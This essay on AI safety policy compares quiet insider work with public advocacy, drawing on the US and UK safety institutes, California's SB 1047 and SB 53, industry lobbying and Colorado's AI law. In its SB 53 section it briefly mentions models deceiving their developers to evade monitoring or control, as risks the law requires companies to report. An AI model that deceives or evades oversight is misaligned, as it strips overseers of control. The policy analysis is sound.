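By the end, OliviaJ and habryka's positions were fairly close. OliviaJ's rule was to answer honestly when asked, never ask others to hide a connection, and otherwise feel free not to mention it. habryka wanted a higher bar for hiding anything, and OliviaJ conceded that her colleagues probably overestimated the downsides of honesty. Both were pleased that Politico had published. OliviaJ thought the reports had so far obstructed very little of the work, though she made that judgement within weeks of the first report, before either congressional letter.

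A commenter who worked at OpenAI argued that outsiders undervalue the work of people in Washington, who cannot talk about their part in successes like the executive order. This is fair, but the same silence also prevents outsiders from checking claims of quiet success. In this case, most of the public evidence that RAND achieved anything comes from its critics.

### The order goes, the institute stays

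In April 2024, two RAND researchers warned that a new president could overturn the order and suggested that Congress consider something more permanent. Cruz quoted the warning in his letter as further evidence against RAND. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, and his administration began work on its own AI plan (Fortune, 2025).

The reports about RAND probably did not cause the revocation, though they gave the order's opponents a more compelling argument. Republicans had already promised to revoke it in their platform of July 2024, two months before Cruz wrote, and Trump cancelled dozens of Biden's other actions at the same time. He would probably have revoked any prominent Biden order on AI, whoever had drafted it.

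The US AI Safety Institute outlasted the order. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left soon after the inauguration and later joined Anthropic. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". Goldman (2026) reports in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that officials who had dismissed Biden's oversight began to want their own in spring 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model proved able to find and exploit weaknesses in software. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and had made agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, said the government might require proof of safety "just like an FDA drug".

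That would have gone well beyond Biden's order, which required companies to report but not to wait for approval. It did not happen that month. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reported that Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had helped talk the president out of signing the new order.

So a good part of what quiet advisers had built came back into use, under officials who did not want to be associated with them. The advisers themselves did less well. Testing AI models was acceptable by then, but a person's previous job could still disqualify them from doing it. The administration dismissed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of his appointment to lead CAISI. Unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had informed them of the appointment. Anthropic was also in a legal fight with the administration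 and had hired several former Biden officials, including Kelly, which probably counted against him. His successor, Chris Fall, had served in Trump's first Energy Department.

CAISI was also short of money. Schumer had announced up to $10 million for the original institute in 2024, and in January 2026 Congress approved up to $10 million more to expand it. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, judged this too little compared with the funding of similar bodies abroad.

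### London

The British government had begun with far more money. In April 2023 it announced £100 million, about $125 million, for what became the Frontier AI Taskforce. In June it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. Two months earlier Hogarth had published a newspaper essay on the race to build "God-like AI", one of the public warnings that habryka thought had moved policy. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, when Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety.

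The institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* counts the institute among the main achievements of working from the inside, because it recruited leading researchers from AI companies to test models and because other countries set up similar institutes. Labour kept the institute after replacing the Conservatives in July 2024. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, not on bias or freedom of speech. It was still testing new models in 2026.

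The American institute is a closer match for the British one than Biden's order is, because both institutes are bodies of researchers, while the order imposed legal duties. Both institutes survived a change of government, though neither kept "safety" in its name. Biden's order did not survive, but Britain had nothing like its reporting rules for a new government to revoke.

Cross-party support partly explains which work survived a change of government. Labour had promised binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models, so it did not object to an institute that tested those models. In Washington, the parties already disagreed over Biden's executive order before the election. But cross-party support cannot be the whole explanation, since CAISI survived under a president who had campaigned against Biden's AI policy.

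The British institute had already been operating under Labour for seven months when Kyle changed its name, so the security framing does not explain its survival. The new name may have helped afterwards, particularly in dealings with the Trump administration. In the United States, Biden had based the reporting rules on a national defence law, but Trump still revoked them.

Technical usefulness is a better explanation for both countries. Ministers who want to know what a new model can do need someone to test it, and few civil servants can. The Trump administration rediscovered this when Mythos appeared. But usefulness doesn't explain why the reporting rules were lost, because information about the largest training runs would also have been useful in 2026.

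The remaining difference is power over companies. Both institutes test models by agreement, and companies can legally decline, whereas the order required companies to report. Labour kept the institute but had not introduced the binding rules from its manifesto by the time it renamed the institute. In both countries, governments kept the advice but delayed or quickly dropped the obligations. Four outcomes in two countries cannot prove much, but this explanation fits all of them without relying on a protective statute, which neither institute had.

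Hogarth's appointment is also relevant to the dispute between habryka and OliviaJ. He had stated his fears in a national newspaper before he took the job, so no reporter could reveal them later, and a Conservative government hired him anyway. Ministers in other countries might have been less welcoming, and Hogarth, unlike a junior congressional fellow, was a successful investor with good contacts. But his case suggests that some advisers in Washington could have been more open about their main concern without losing access.

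## Two California bills and the dispute over staying out of public view

California's legislature passed two bills in two years to impose the kind of binding duties on AI companies that the US and UK governments had dropped or postponed. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. SB 1047 caused a national argument and SB 53 a much smaller one, so the pair looks like a test of whether staying out of public view helps.

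### What the bills required

California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, the figure in Biden's executive order, if the computation cost over $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Companies renting out large computing clusters would have had to find out whether a customer meant to train such a model.

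SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. The largest developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, but they decide what it contains. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The comparison below draws on the text of SB 1047 and on the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis from the last days of the session. The Senate votes come from *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

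| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over $10^{26}$ operations and $100 million of computation | Over $10^{26}$ operations; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed, but large developers must publish a summary of their risk assessment |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
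| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Highest penalty for developers | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Final Senate vote | 30–9 | 29–8 |

The penalties differ greatly for expensive models. For a model whose computation cost $100 million, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. At $1 billion, the penalties would have been up to $100 million and $300 million. The SB 53 maximum is $1 million in both cases, less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to have the full duties.

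SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in a few places. The percentage penalties in SB 1047 applied only when a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, whereas SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer for failing to publish a required document. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A developer must also report any incident in which a model deceives it to evade monitoring, if the incident happens outside a test designed to provoke this and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

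### Who fought, and how publicly

Three groups sponsored SB 1047: the political arm of Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, the youth organisation Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action. Elon Musk and Geoffrey Hinton publicly backed the bill. Gluck (2024) reported in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that OpenAI was among its many opponents in Silicon Valley. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House of Representatives, issued a statement against it, and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in *Fortune* that it would harm research.

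Both sides contributed to the publicity around SB 1047. Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) put the industry's opposition in its headline. The sponsors were pleased with the attention. Their press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), claimed that the bill had brought AI safety to the forefront of a national movement. Sponsors have a reason to claim some success after a defeat, but Newsom partly agreed, writing in the California Governor's Office's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that the bill had "magnified the conversation" about threats from AI.

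Two of the three sponsors returned for SB 53, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety's political arm. More than 50 organisations registered support, including Anthropic, the University of California, and several unions and parents' groups. Five opposed the bill outright, including the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress. Four more, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, opposed it unless the legislature amended it further.

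SB 53 was hardly secret, and Newsom publicized the signing. His office announced it under the headline *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), and his signing statement called the law a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Without counts of news coverage for each bill, the difference in publicity remains an impression. Clearly, though, fewer famous people spoke out about the second bill, and this time a leading AI company supported it.

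### Why the pair is a poor test

The most obvious problem is that SB 53 required much less. Lawmakers also narrowed it during the session "to address opposition concerns", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed contractors, including outside testers, from the whistleblower protections. A more public campaign for a bill this modest might also have succeeded.

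SB 53 also drew on an expert report. After the veto, Newsom set up a working group, led by Li and two others, which published its recommendations in June 2025. Newsom had some reason to sign a bill based on a report he had commissioned, and Li's opposition to SB 1047 made the report harder for industry to dismiss. But lawmakers followed only some of its advice. SB 53 requires no audits, although the group had recommended independent evaluation of companies' safety measures, and it includes a threshold based on a developer's size, which the group had cautioned against.

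That threshold also casts doubt on Newsom's stated reasons for his veto. His main complaint was that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security". SB 53 uses the same computation threshold and confines most duties to companies with large revenues. The business groups that opposed it reasonably pointed out that it missed small developers of dangerous models. Newsom had also asked for a law based on evidence, and the report at least addressed that complaint. Still, he accepted a bill that was narrower in the respect he had criticised once it cost companies much less.

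The Senate votes further weaken the comparison. Of the senators who voted, 77% supported SB 1047 and 78% supported SB 53. SB 1047 also passed the Assembly by 48 to 16. The controversy therefore seems to have made little difference to legislators, and the opposite outcomes were due to one governor. He had an industry to protect and may have had national ambitions, and a quieter SB 1047 campaign would not have changed either.

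The two bills are connected. The veto of the first led to the working group, whose report led to the safety provisions of SB 53, as Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53* (2025) also describes. The first bill's very public failure may have been necessary for SB 53 to pass more quietly. Anthropic's letter of support contrasted SB 53 with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year, which suggests that the first bill made the second look moderate. It is equally possible that a disclosure bill in 2024 would have passed immediately and saved a year.

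### What a theory of business power predicts

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper gives a general reason to distrust quiet methods. His *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) examines the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters followed takeover law, and company managers mostly got the rules they wanted. They knew more about the subject than politicians did, they had permanent lobbyists, and governments often left the drafting to working groups full of business people. Journalists also relied on business for explanations. Voters were angry about executive pay, however, which gave politicians a reason to defy managers. Business has its largest advantage on issues that few voters follow, and loses much of it when voters pay attention.

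Companies stopped SB 1047 without a struggle, whereas Culpepper's theory predicts that they would have struggled if the bill was high-salience. The theory depends on voters, however, and the people arguing about SB 1047 were mostly technologists, investors, politicians and journalists. Media attention was high for a state bill, but voter priority was probably very low, as it still was in Trippenbach and colleagues' survey the following year. Newsom could veto the bill without expecting many Californians to vote against him for it. On this reading, SB 1047 was not high-salience in Culpepper's sense, and the companies kept their usual advantage.

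SB 53 drew little public attention, so Culpepper's theory predicts that business should largely get its way. Business did win most of the arguments over content, as the list of amendments shows, but not all of them. The trade associations called even a $1 million fine excessive for "a possible paperwork error" and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes, which they did not get. By then Anthropic openly disagreed with other businesses, and a theory about how business prevails over other groups explains less when businesses are divided.

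Both results therefore fit the theory if neither bill was salient to voters, but in that case they don't show what would happen with a bill that was. They do suggest that companies have the best chance of weakening a rule when nobody else is reading the amendments, a drawback of quiet work that its defenders tend to overlook.

### Leicht's case for low salience

Anton Leicht, a researcher who writes on AI policy, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from low salience. He argues in *Seductive Salience* that many advocates misunderstand how politicians use a popular issue when they assume that, if voters care about AI, politicians will write laws that suit what the public wants. Once jobs, for example, become the salient part of AI politics, people will blame AI for unemployment whatever its real cause. Support for a law will then depend on the economy and other news, and very little on whether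 the law is good.

He expects the public to get a distorted picture in any case. The benefits of AI are spread thinly through the economy, so hardly anyone credits AI with them, while job losses in one town are easy to see. The dangers he considers most pressing, such as misuse in biology or unpredictable behaviour by advanced models, may lead to disaster without clear warning. Many critics of AI also think it is a scam, which makes them poor allies for people who fear that it will become too capable.

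Leicht recommends keeping only some issues out of public view. He divides them by how much precision they require and whether anything can happen without public backing. Large-scale redistribution in response to job losses will never pass quietly, so its supporters need voters. Public anger is also effective at blocking proposals, because people can oppose the same proposal for different reasons. It worked that way against the proposed federal ban on state AI laws in 2025. Writing rules for the most capable models is harder. A well-meant but heavy-handed law could, for instance, make things worse by leading companies to keep their best models for internal use, where the public can't see what they can do. Leicht puts safety rules for frontier models and international treaties among the measures to keep out of view.

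For issues that will become salient anyway, he recommends preparing proposals that fit what politicians will want to say. Someone who expects anger over lost jobs could persuade likely populists now that higher corporate taxes would be better policy than a tax on AI use, and just as popular. This would cost little before the anger arrives. (The critics of 2023 had wanted much the same preparation.)

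The obvious objection is that this keeps the public out of a decision that affects everyone. Leicht says the worry keeps him up too. He answers that elected representatives may try to solve a problem during their term and let voters judge the result, and that he wants only a delay, until about the next presidential election. That fairly describes representative government, but the delay helps only if representatives use it to act. It also gives companies longer to enjoy the advantages Culpepper describes.

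In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025, Leicht makes a separate case against recruiting the public. He argues that a popular movement needs a fixed demand, while useful AI policy keeps changing with the technology. A movement built around pausing at the level of GPT-4, or around a threshold of $10^{25}$ operations, would by now have an unworkable demand. Road safety campaigners could move from seatbelts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count deaths. Nobody can observe a fall in extinction risk, so an AI safety movement would have no agreed way to tell when to change its demands, and people with more popular grievances might take it over.

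He also fears that organising support would make existing support look fake. Senators voted 99–1 against the ban on state laws partly because they believed ordinary voters opposed it. If well-funded safety groups had already been building a movement on the populist right, the ban's supporters could have called the phone calls manufactured. Leicht prefers small organisations that represent particular groups on particular issues, such as Encode.

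### How the bills bear on his argument

SB 1047 gives little support to the claim that attention makes law imprecise. The bill the legislature passed was 20-odd pages of careful definitions, with separate thresholds for training a model and for modifying one. It covered internal use beyond training and testing, and let a state agency update the thresholds every year. Attention seems to have weakened the bill and then kept it from becoming law, but it did not make the text vague. Leicht could reply that this attention came from insiders and that populist attention would be worse. That may well be right, but SB 1047 would then be no evidence for his view.

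The fate of SB 53 fits better. In an earlier 2025 essay, Leicht argued that quiet bipartisan lawmaking works only for policies that take little political capital, since more demanding ones give somebody a reason to object publicly. SB 53 met that condition by the time it passed. But in the same essay he advised the safety movement against preparing for another fight like SB 1047 in California, because such "poisoned wins" would bring too little benefit and too much blame. Wiener and his sponsors tried again within the year and got SB 53 passed. Whether the law was worth having depends on how much one thinks published frameworks and incident reports achieve.

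Leicht's earlier essay says SB 1047 also hurt safety advocates because anyone can look up which side an expert took. He thinks this discredited them with politicians who saw AI safety as a Democratic cause. It does not seem to have mattered much in California, where many groups concerned with extinction risk openly supported SB 53 and the governor still signed it. It might matter more to a Republican office in Washington.

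Encode is an awkward example for him because it sponsored SB 1047 as well as SB 53. An organisation of the kind he recommends therefore took part in the fight he regrets. A narrow focus may protect an organisation's reputation without keeping it out of public disputes.

### Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez

Leicht's main example of public attention to AI going wrong is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, which he discusses as an attempt at an AI pause. In February 2026, Sanders met two of the people most worried about extinction, Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares, at MIRI's Berkeley office, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

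In Leicht's account, the anti-corporate wing of the Democratic Party would eventually have turned against AI anyway, because AI fits its general complaint about unaccountable companies. Safety advocates reached that wing early and added their own concerns to its message. He admits that this "sounds a lot like success", but he considers the policy unsound and thinks it has almost no chance of becoming law. He says that even likely supporters defend the bill only as a way to send a message. The issue's future now depends largely on what voters think of democratic socialism. He would rather advocates had given Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez workable ideas about AI and workers before they called for a pause.

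This is one man's hostile description of a bill, and an advocate who thinks disaster is likely could accept nearly all of it. Leicht says that publicity raises variance, making both very good and very bad outcomes more likely. Someone who expects extinction by default should want more variance. His objection is strongest for people who think quiet progress has a decent chance of being enough.

Leicht also says that this wing of the party would have opposed AI anyway, yet that advocates "awakened a dynamic they can no longer control". Both can be true only if the advocates mainly changed the timing and wording of the opposition. He concedes something similar about salience in general, writing elsewhere that "You can't fight salience" but can delay or hasten it. If so, the harm he blames on advocates is limited to lost time and any damage from associating the word "pause" with a socialist.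 That damage could last longer than the lost time. It would be an early case of advocates contributing to partisan coding, which should not happen according to the simple defence of quiet work. But the bill has changed no law, so its effect on policy so far is close to zero, and Leicht has not yet shown that it prevented a better law.

*Transformer* reports the opposite view from Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First. He says Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and organised constituencies will shape what it does. If safety advocates stay out, he argues, others will write the law without them. This answers the hope that silence keeps an issue in expert hands. It does less to answer the worry about precision, because mobilising supporters gives advocates some power over whether Congress acts but much less over the wording of the law.

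### Soares on saying it plainly

Soares thinks advocates have been too timid, including about SB 1047. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, from mid-2025, he urges people to say openly and without embarrassment that AI could kill everyone, because listeners pick up on shame. He recalls a dinner at which his companions raised mild worries about Iran's nuclear programme with an elected official. The official replied that a greater concern was superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

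Soares had advised friends who were drafting SB 1047 to be far more explicit about extinction and to ask for rules with real force. After the veto, one of them concluded that his advice was wrong, because the bill had been slightly too controversial and a weaker version might have passed. Soares took the failure as evidence for his own view. He argues that a bill asking for annual reports makes no sense if its drafters believe everyone may die, and that politicians therefore suspected it was meant to protect established companies from competitors. He quotes Ted Cruz and JD Vance attacking regulation on those grounds.

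On balance, the bills count slightly against this. Soares describes SB 1047 as more or less a requirement to file annual safety reports, but it also required a shutdown capability and audits, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. The remarks by Cruz and Vance were about AI regulation in general, and neither man had a vote in Sacramento. Newsom gave no sign of finding the authors' motives fishy, and wrote that he agreed with Wiener that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". A bill with even weaker demands then became law, as the friend's theory would predict.

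Soares is right that SB 1047 never mentioned extinction. Its findings refer to weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. But a bill can describe risks plainly without making strong demands, and SB 53 suggests that plain language about losing control of AI may not alarm legislators, at least when a bill's duties are light. SB 53 passed even though it lists a model "evading the control" of its developer among the catastrophic risks, and even though the committee's analysis quoted the 2023 statement on extinction and discussed models that deceive their makers.

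Soares's other evidence comes from readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five praised the book strongly and one gave a qualified statement. That is a better response than most people would have guessed, but it comes from a small group who were deciding whether to support a book and had nothing to lose if AI were regulated. Most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book privately would not do so in public. Soares reports that the friend who helped draft SB 1047 was surprised by the endorsements but still doubted that the same boldness would have worked in 2023.

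### Elmore on pressure from outside

Holly Elmore, who founded the US branch of the campaign group PauseAI, argued in 2023 that the field was using only half of the available methods, because nearly everyone was working inside companies and governments and hardly anyone was pressing them from outside. She borrowed the idea from campaigns for farm animals, where companies agree to modest reforms partly because more radical groups threaten something worse. She argued that public pressure would also help insiders, since a company that fears voters has more reason to let outside researchers test its models.

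Elmore answered the charge of imprecision by saying that campaigners' job is to show that people want AI development to stop until companies can prove it is safe, while legislators and experts work out the details. She argued that "Pause AI" is simple enough for this, whereas "align AI" means little to most people and "regulate AI" could mean anything. She admitted that politicisation was the main danger, and imagined Donald Trump adopting the slogan and ruining it for everyone who dislikes him. But she expected AI to become political whatever advocates did, and thought a broad coalition was the best protection.

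The California bills partly support her argument, because an ambitious proposal failed and a modest one then passed with a company's backing. They don't quite fit the mechanism she described, since SB 1047 was a technical bill written largely by insiders, and no mass movement was threatening Newsom with something worse. In the polls she relied on, clear majorities favoured caution and 58% supported a six-month pause, but voters gave the subject so little priority that this support did not give Newsom a reason to sign.

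Campaigns like Elmore's have also stayed small. Transformer reported in late 2025 that she said protests draw few people because those who understand the issue "tend to not like protesting". A march on Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. The following month someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a man who had reportedly posted in PauseAI's online chat. PauseAI condemned the attack. Leicht had warned about this kind of guilt by association, which can hurt moderate groups when outsiders cannot tell them apart from radical ones. Both bills were finished before the attack, so their outcomes cannot show whether it hurt moderate groups.

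### When companies refuse to compromise

Leicht's approach works only if companies are willing to bargain. If they spend heavily to block every rule, advocates gain nothing from discretion and can only turn to publicity. Leicht calls this reaction rational and addresses his answer mainly to industry. He argues that companies that refuse to compromise push moderate advocates to ally with populists, and gain a few months without rules but face much harsher ones later. He wants both sides to settle while public anger is still only a threat. He also rejects the comparison with tobacco, because AI safety groups have money, experts and access in Washington, while tobacco campaigners were poor and shut out and had to go to the public.

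But Leicht's threat of a populist backlash will make companies compromise only if they expect one, and they expect one partly because people like Elmore and Soares are trying to bring it about. If every advocate took Leicht's advice, companies would have less to fear. He is relying on other advocates to ignore his advice, or on public anger arising without them, which his own concession about salience makes quite likely.

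The evidence on refusal is mixed. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 after legislators had already weakened it, and trade associations kept opposing SB 53 despite repeated concessions. In August 2025, while SB 53 was still before the legislature, investors and AI executives launched super PACs to oppose candidates who favour regulation. Anthropic supported SB 53, however, and gave a commercial reason. It wrote that the leading companies already published safety frameworks like those the bill required, and that without a law competition might tempt them to disclose less.

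Other states followed. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December lowered the maximums to $1 million and $3 million, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. In 2026 Illinois passed SB 315 and California passed SB 813, both with support from AI companies. By then AI was in the news far more than during the fight over SB 1047, so heavy attention evidently does not prevent states from passing technical laws about the most capable models.

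Leicht can claim these laws as the sort of negotiated compromise he favours. Voters angry about AI in 2026 were mostly not angry about incident reports, so the bills could stay obscure even while AI had the public's attention. Advocates of publicity can answer that companies accept state rules more readily when the public mood makes stricter ones plausible. Company support is consistent with both explanations, and also with a third, that the laws required little the companies were not already doing. SB 1047 required more, and would have needed only enough company support to persuade the governor to sign it.

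## Industry opposition, from the first manifestos to the super PACs

In Brussels, companies lobbied against rules for general-purpose AI before ChatGPT came out. In Washington, most of the organised opposition to AI safety rules came afterwards, so it could have been a response to ChatGPT or to the public warnings of 2023. If companies fought rules unrelated to extinction as hard as rules meant to prevent it, they did not need AI risk advocates to provoke them.

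### More lobbyists, mostly from other industries

The number of organisations lobbying the US government on AI rose from 158 in 2022 to 451 in 2023 (Henshall, 2024, *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?*). By 2025 it was 774, according to an analysis by OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in American politics, in Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying, AI Is Now a Major Area of Focus*.

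In *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted individual lobbyists instead. Both authors work for Public Citizen, a campaign group that wants Congress to regulate AI.

| Year | Lobbyists who reported work on AI | Share of all federal lobbyists |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,311 | 11% |
| 2021 | 1,269 | 10% |
| 2022 | 1,332 | 11% |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 17% |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 24% |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 26% |

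These figures include lobbying on self-driving vehicles and data centres, although 90% of the 2025 lobbyists mentioned AI itself. A lobbyist who mentioned AI once in a year counts as much as one who worked on nothing else.

The three flat years and the jump of two-thirds in 2023 match what step 2 of the defence predicts, since attention arrived that year and lobbyists came with it. But not all lobbying on AI opposes AI rules. Unions, universities and advocacy groups accounted for 18% of the hiring in 2025, and some companies mainly wanted contracts. Lockheed Martin, for example, listed AI alongside hypersonic missiles and the F-35 aircraft when it lobbied on the defence budget.

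Most of these lobbyists were probably not responding to warnings about extinction either. Public Citizen found in an earlier count that 80% of the AI lobbyists in 2023 worked for industries outside technology, such as finance, health care and transport. An insurer has far more reason to lobby over whether it may use AI to set premiums than over a letter about pausing the training of large models. According to the OpenSecrets analysis, the number of organisations lobbying on AI grew by 44% overall from 2023 to 2024, but by 64% in health care and 96% in finance, insurance and property.

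The large AI developers were in a different position, because the warnings were about their products. Microsoft hired 63 AI lobbyists in 2025 and Meta hired 55. Henshall noted that many companies sounded cooperative about regulation in public but took a different line in private meetings. In ABC News's *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, lawmakers and lobbyists said the lobbying had worked, since no federal AI law was moving. But Congress often fails to legislate even without lobbying, so this is weak evidence of the lobbyists' influence.

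### Andreessen's two essays

At least one prominent opponent, Marc Andreessen, named the extinction warnings as his reason. Andreessen co-founded the browser company Netscape and later the technology venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. On 6 June 2023, a week after the Center for AI Safety's statement, he published a 7,000-word defence of AI. *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023) discussed five supposed risks, starting with extinction. Andreessen called the idea that AI will decide to kill people "a profound category error", arguing that AI is mathematics and code and lacks the drives that evolution gave animals. He also complained that believers in this risk had no testable hypothesis and could not say how anyone would recognise a danger zone.

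Andreessen borrowed a theory about reform movements from economics. Sincere Baptists campaigned for the ban on alcohol that the United States imposed in the 1920s, and bootleggers made fortunes from it. According to the theory, the bootleggers in such movements get what they want. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists of AI are people who really fear catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who want licensing rules that would keep start-ups out of the market. Sam Altman had asked Congress for regulation the month before.

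Andreessen also counted salaried safety researchers as bootleggers, because somebody pays them "to be doomers". His links for this charge included a grant announcement from the Future of Humanity Institute and a Stanford report on AI. The critic Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, followed the Stanford link and found researchers describing many benefits as well as some causes for concern. Elsewhere the essay links to the pause letter, Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* and the news that Hinton had left Google.

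Marc Andreessen said he wrote his essay because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington and Brussels, and he couldn't let the resulting demands for regulation continue (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*). In the interview Shin was reporting on, Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, he called Bostrom's *Superintelligence* the "catechism urtext" of the doomers. He said he had become more vocal partly because some doomers had helped invent the technology, which gave their predictions about society an authority he thought they had not earned. So the warnings from famous scientists, which did the most to get extinction into the news, also provoked him.

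It is harder to say how he would have behaved without them. He had been publishing essays in defence of technology since 2011, and four of the five risks discussed in this essay were social harm, unemployment, inequality and misuse. As an investor in start-ups, he would also have had a financial reason to oppose licensing, whoever proposed it.

His next essay makes the warnings look even less important, because it reads as though he would have fought environmentalists or AI ethics researchers over AI rules even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published that October, Andreessen (2023) described a six-decade campaign of "demoralization" against technology under twelve names. The list began with "existential risk", followed by sustainability, corporate social responsibility, "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and others. He blamed the precautionary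 principle for holding back nuclear power, and he called preventing AI that would have saved lives a form of murder. Axios wrote in *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) that the list of enemies spoiled what could have been a powerful argument.

### Colorado's law on discrimination

In May 2024 Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed Senate Bill 24-205, the first broad state AI law in the United States. It covered systems that help decide who gets a job interview, a mortgage, an insurance policy or medical care. Companies would have had to assess these systems, run a risk-management programme and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The law had no special rules for the most capable models and did not address extinction risk.

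One of the Colorado act's architects was Manny Rutinel, a Democratic state legislator, and its supporters were not the people who had written the open letters. *Colorado Act Legislation*, by the law firm Taft, describes years of negotiation between groups that wanted stronger consumer protection and others worried about the cost to business.

AI companies and Governor Jared Polis objected to Colorado's AI Act very soon after it passed, according to Mondaq's *What To Know About Colorado’s Repeal And Replacement Of Its Landmark AI Act*. Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* reports that business groups and even some consumer advocates also objected. Legislators could not agree on amendments, so they postponed the law's start date from February to June 2026.

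On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI law. It argued that the law's duty to prevent discrimination would compel speech by forcing it to redesign the answers of its chatbot, Grok, to fit the state's idea of fairness. The Justice Department took xAI's side on 24 April, the first time the federal government had tried to get a state AI law struck down. It argued that the law would push companies into making decisions by race and sex. Three days later a magistrate judge approved an agreement that Colorado would not enforce the law while the case went on.

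Legislators introduced a replacement on 1 May and passed it within eight days, by 57–6 and 34–1, according to Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Anti-Discrimination Law Is Dead Before It Ever Took Effect* (2026). Polis signed it on 14 May. The new law drops the duty to avoid discrimination, the yearly assessments and the risk-management programmes. Companies must still tell people beforehand that AI is involved, explain a refusal within 30 days and let people ask for a review by a human who can overrule the system, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026). Tech Times slightly understates these duties when it says companies only have to tell people afterwards that AI was involved. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

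So an AI law that had nothing to do with extinction met almost every kind of opposition that a safety law could expect, and it did not survive. Musk had signed the pause letter and backed SB 1047, so his company is very unlikely to have sued because he found talk of AI catastrophe hysterical.

The comparison is imperfect. Colorado's legislators acted eighteen months after ChatGPT, when two open letters and Andreessen's essays had made AI regulation controversial, and some companies may have fought harder than they would have in a calmer year. People with no stake in the industry also criticized the law, so some of the resistance may have been to its drafting.

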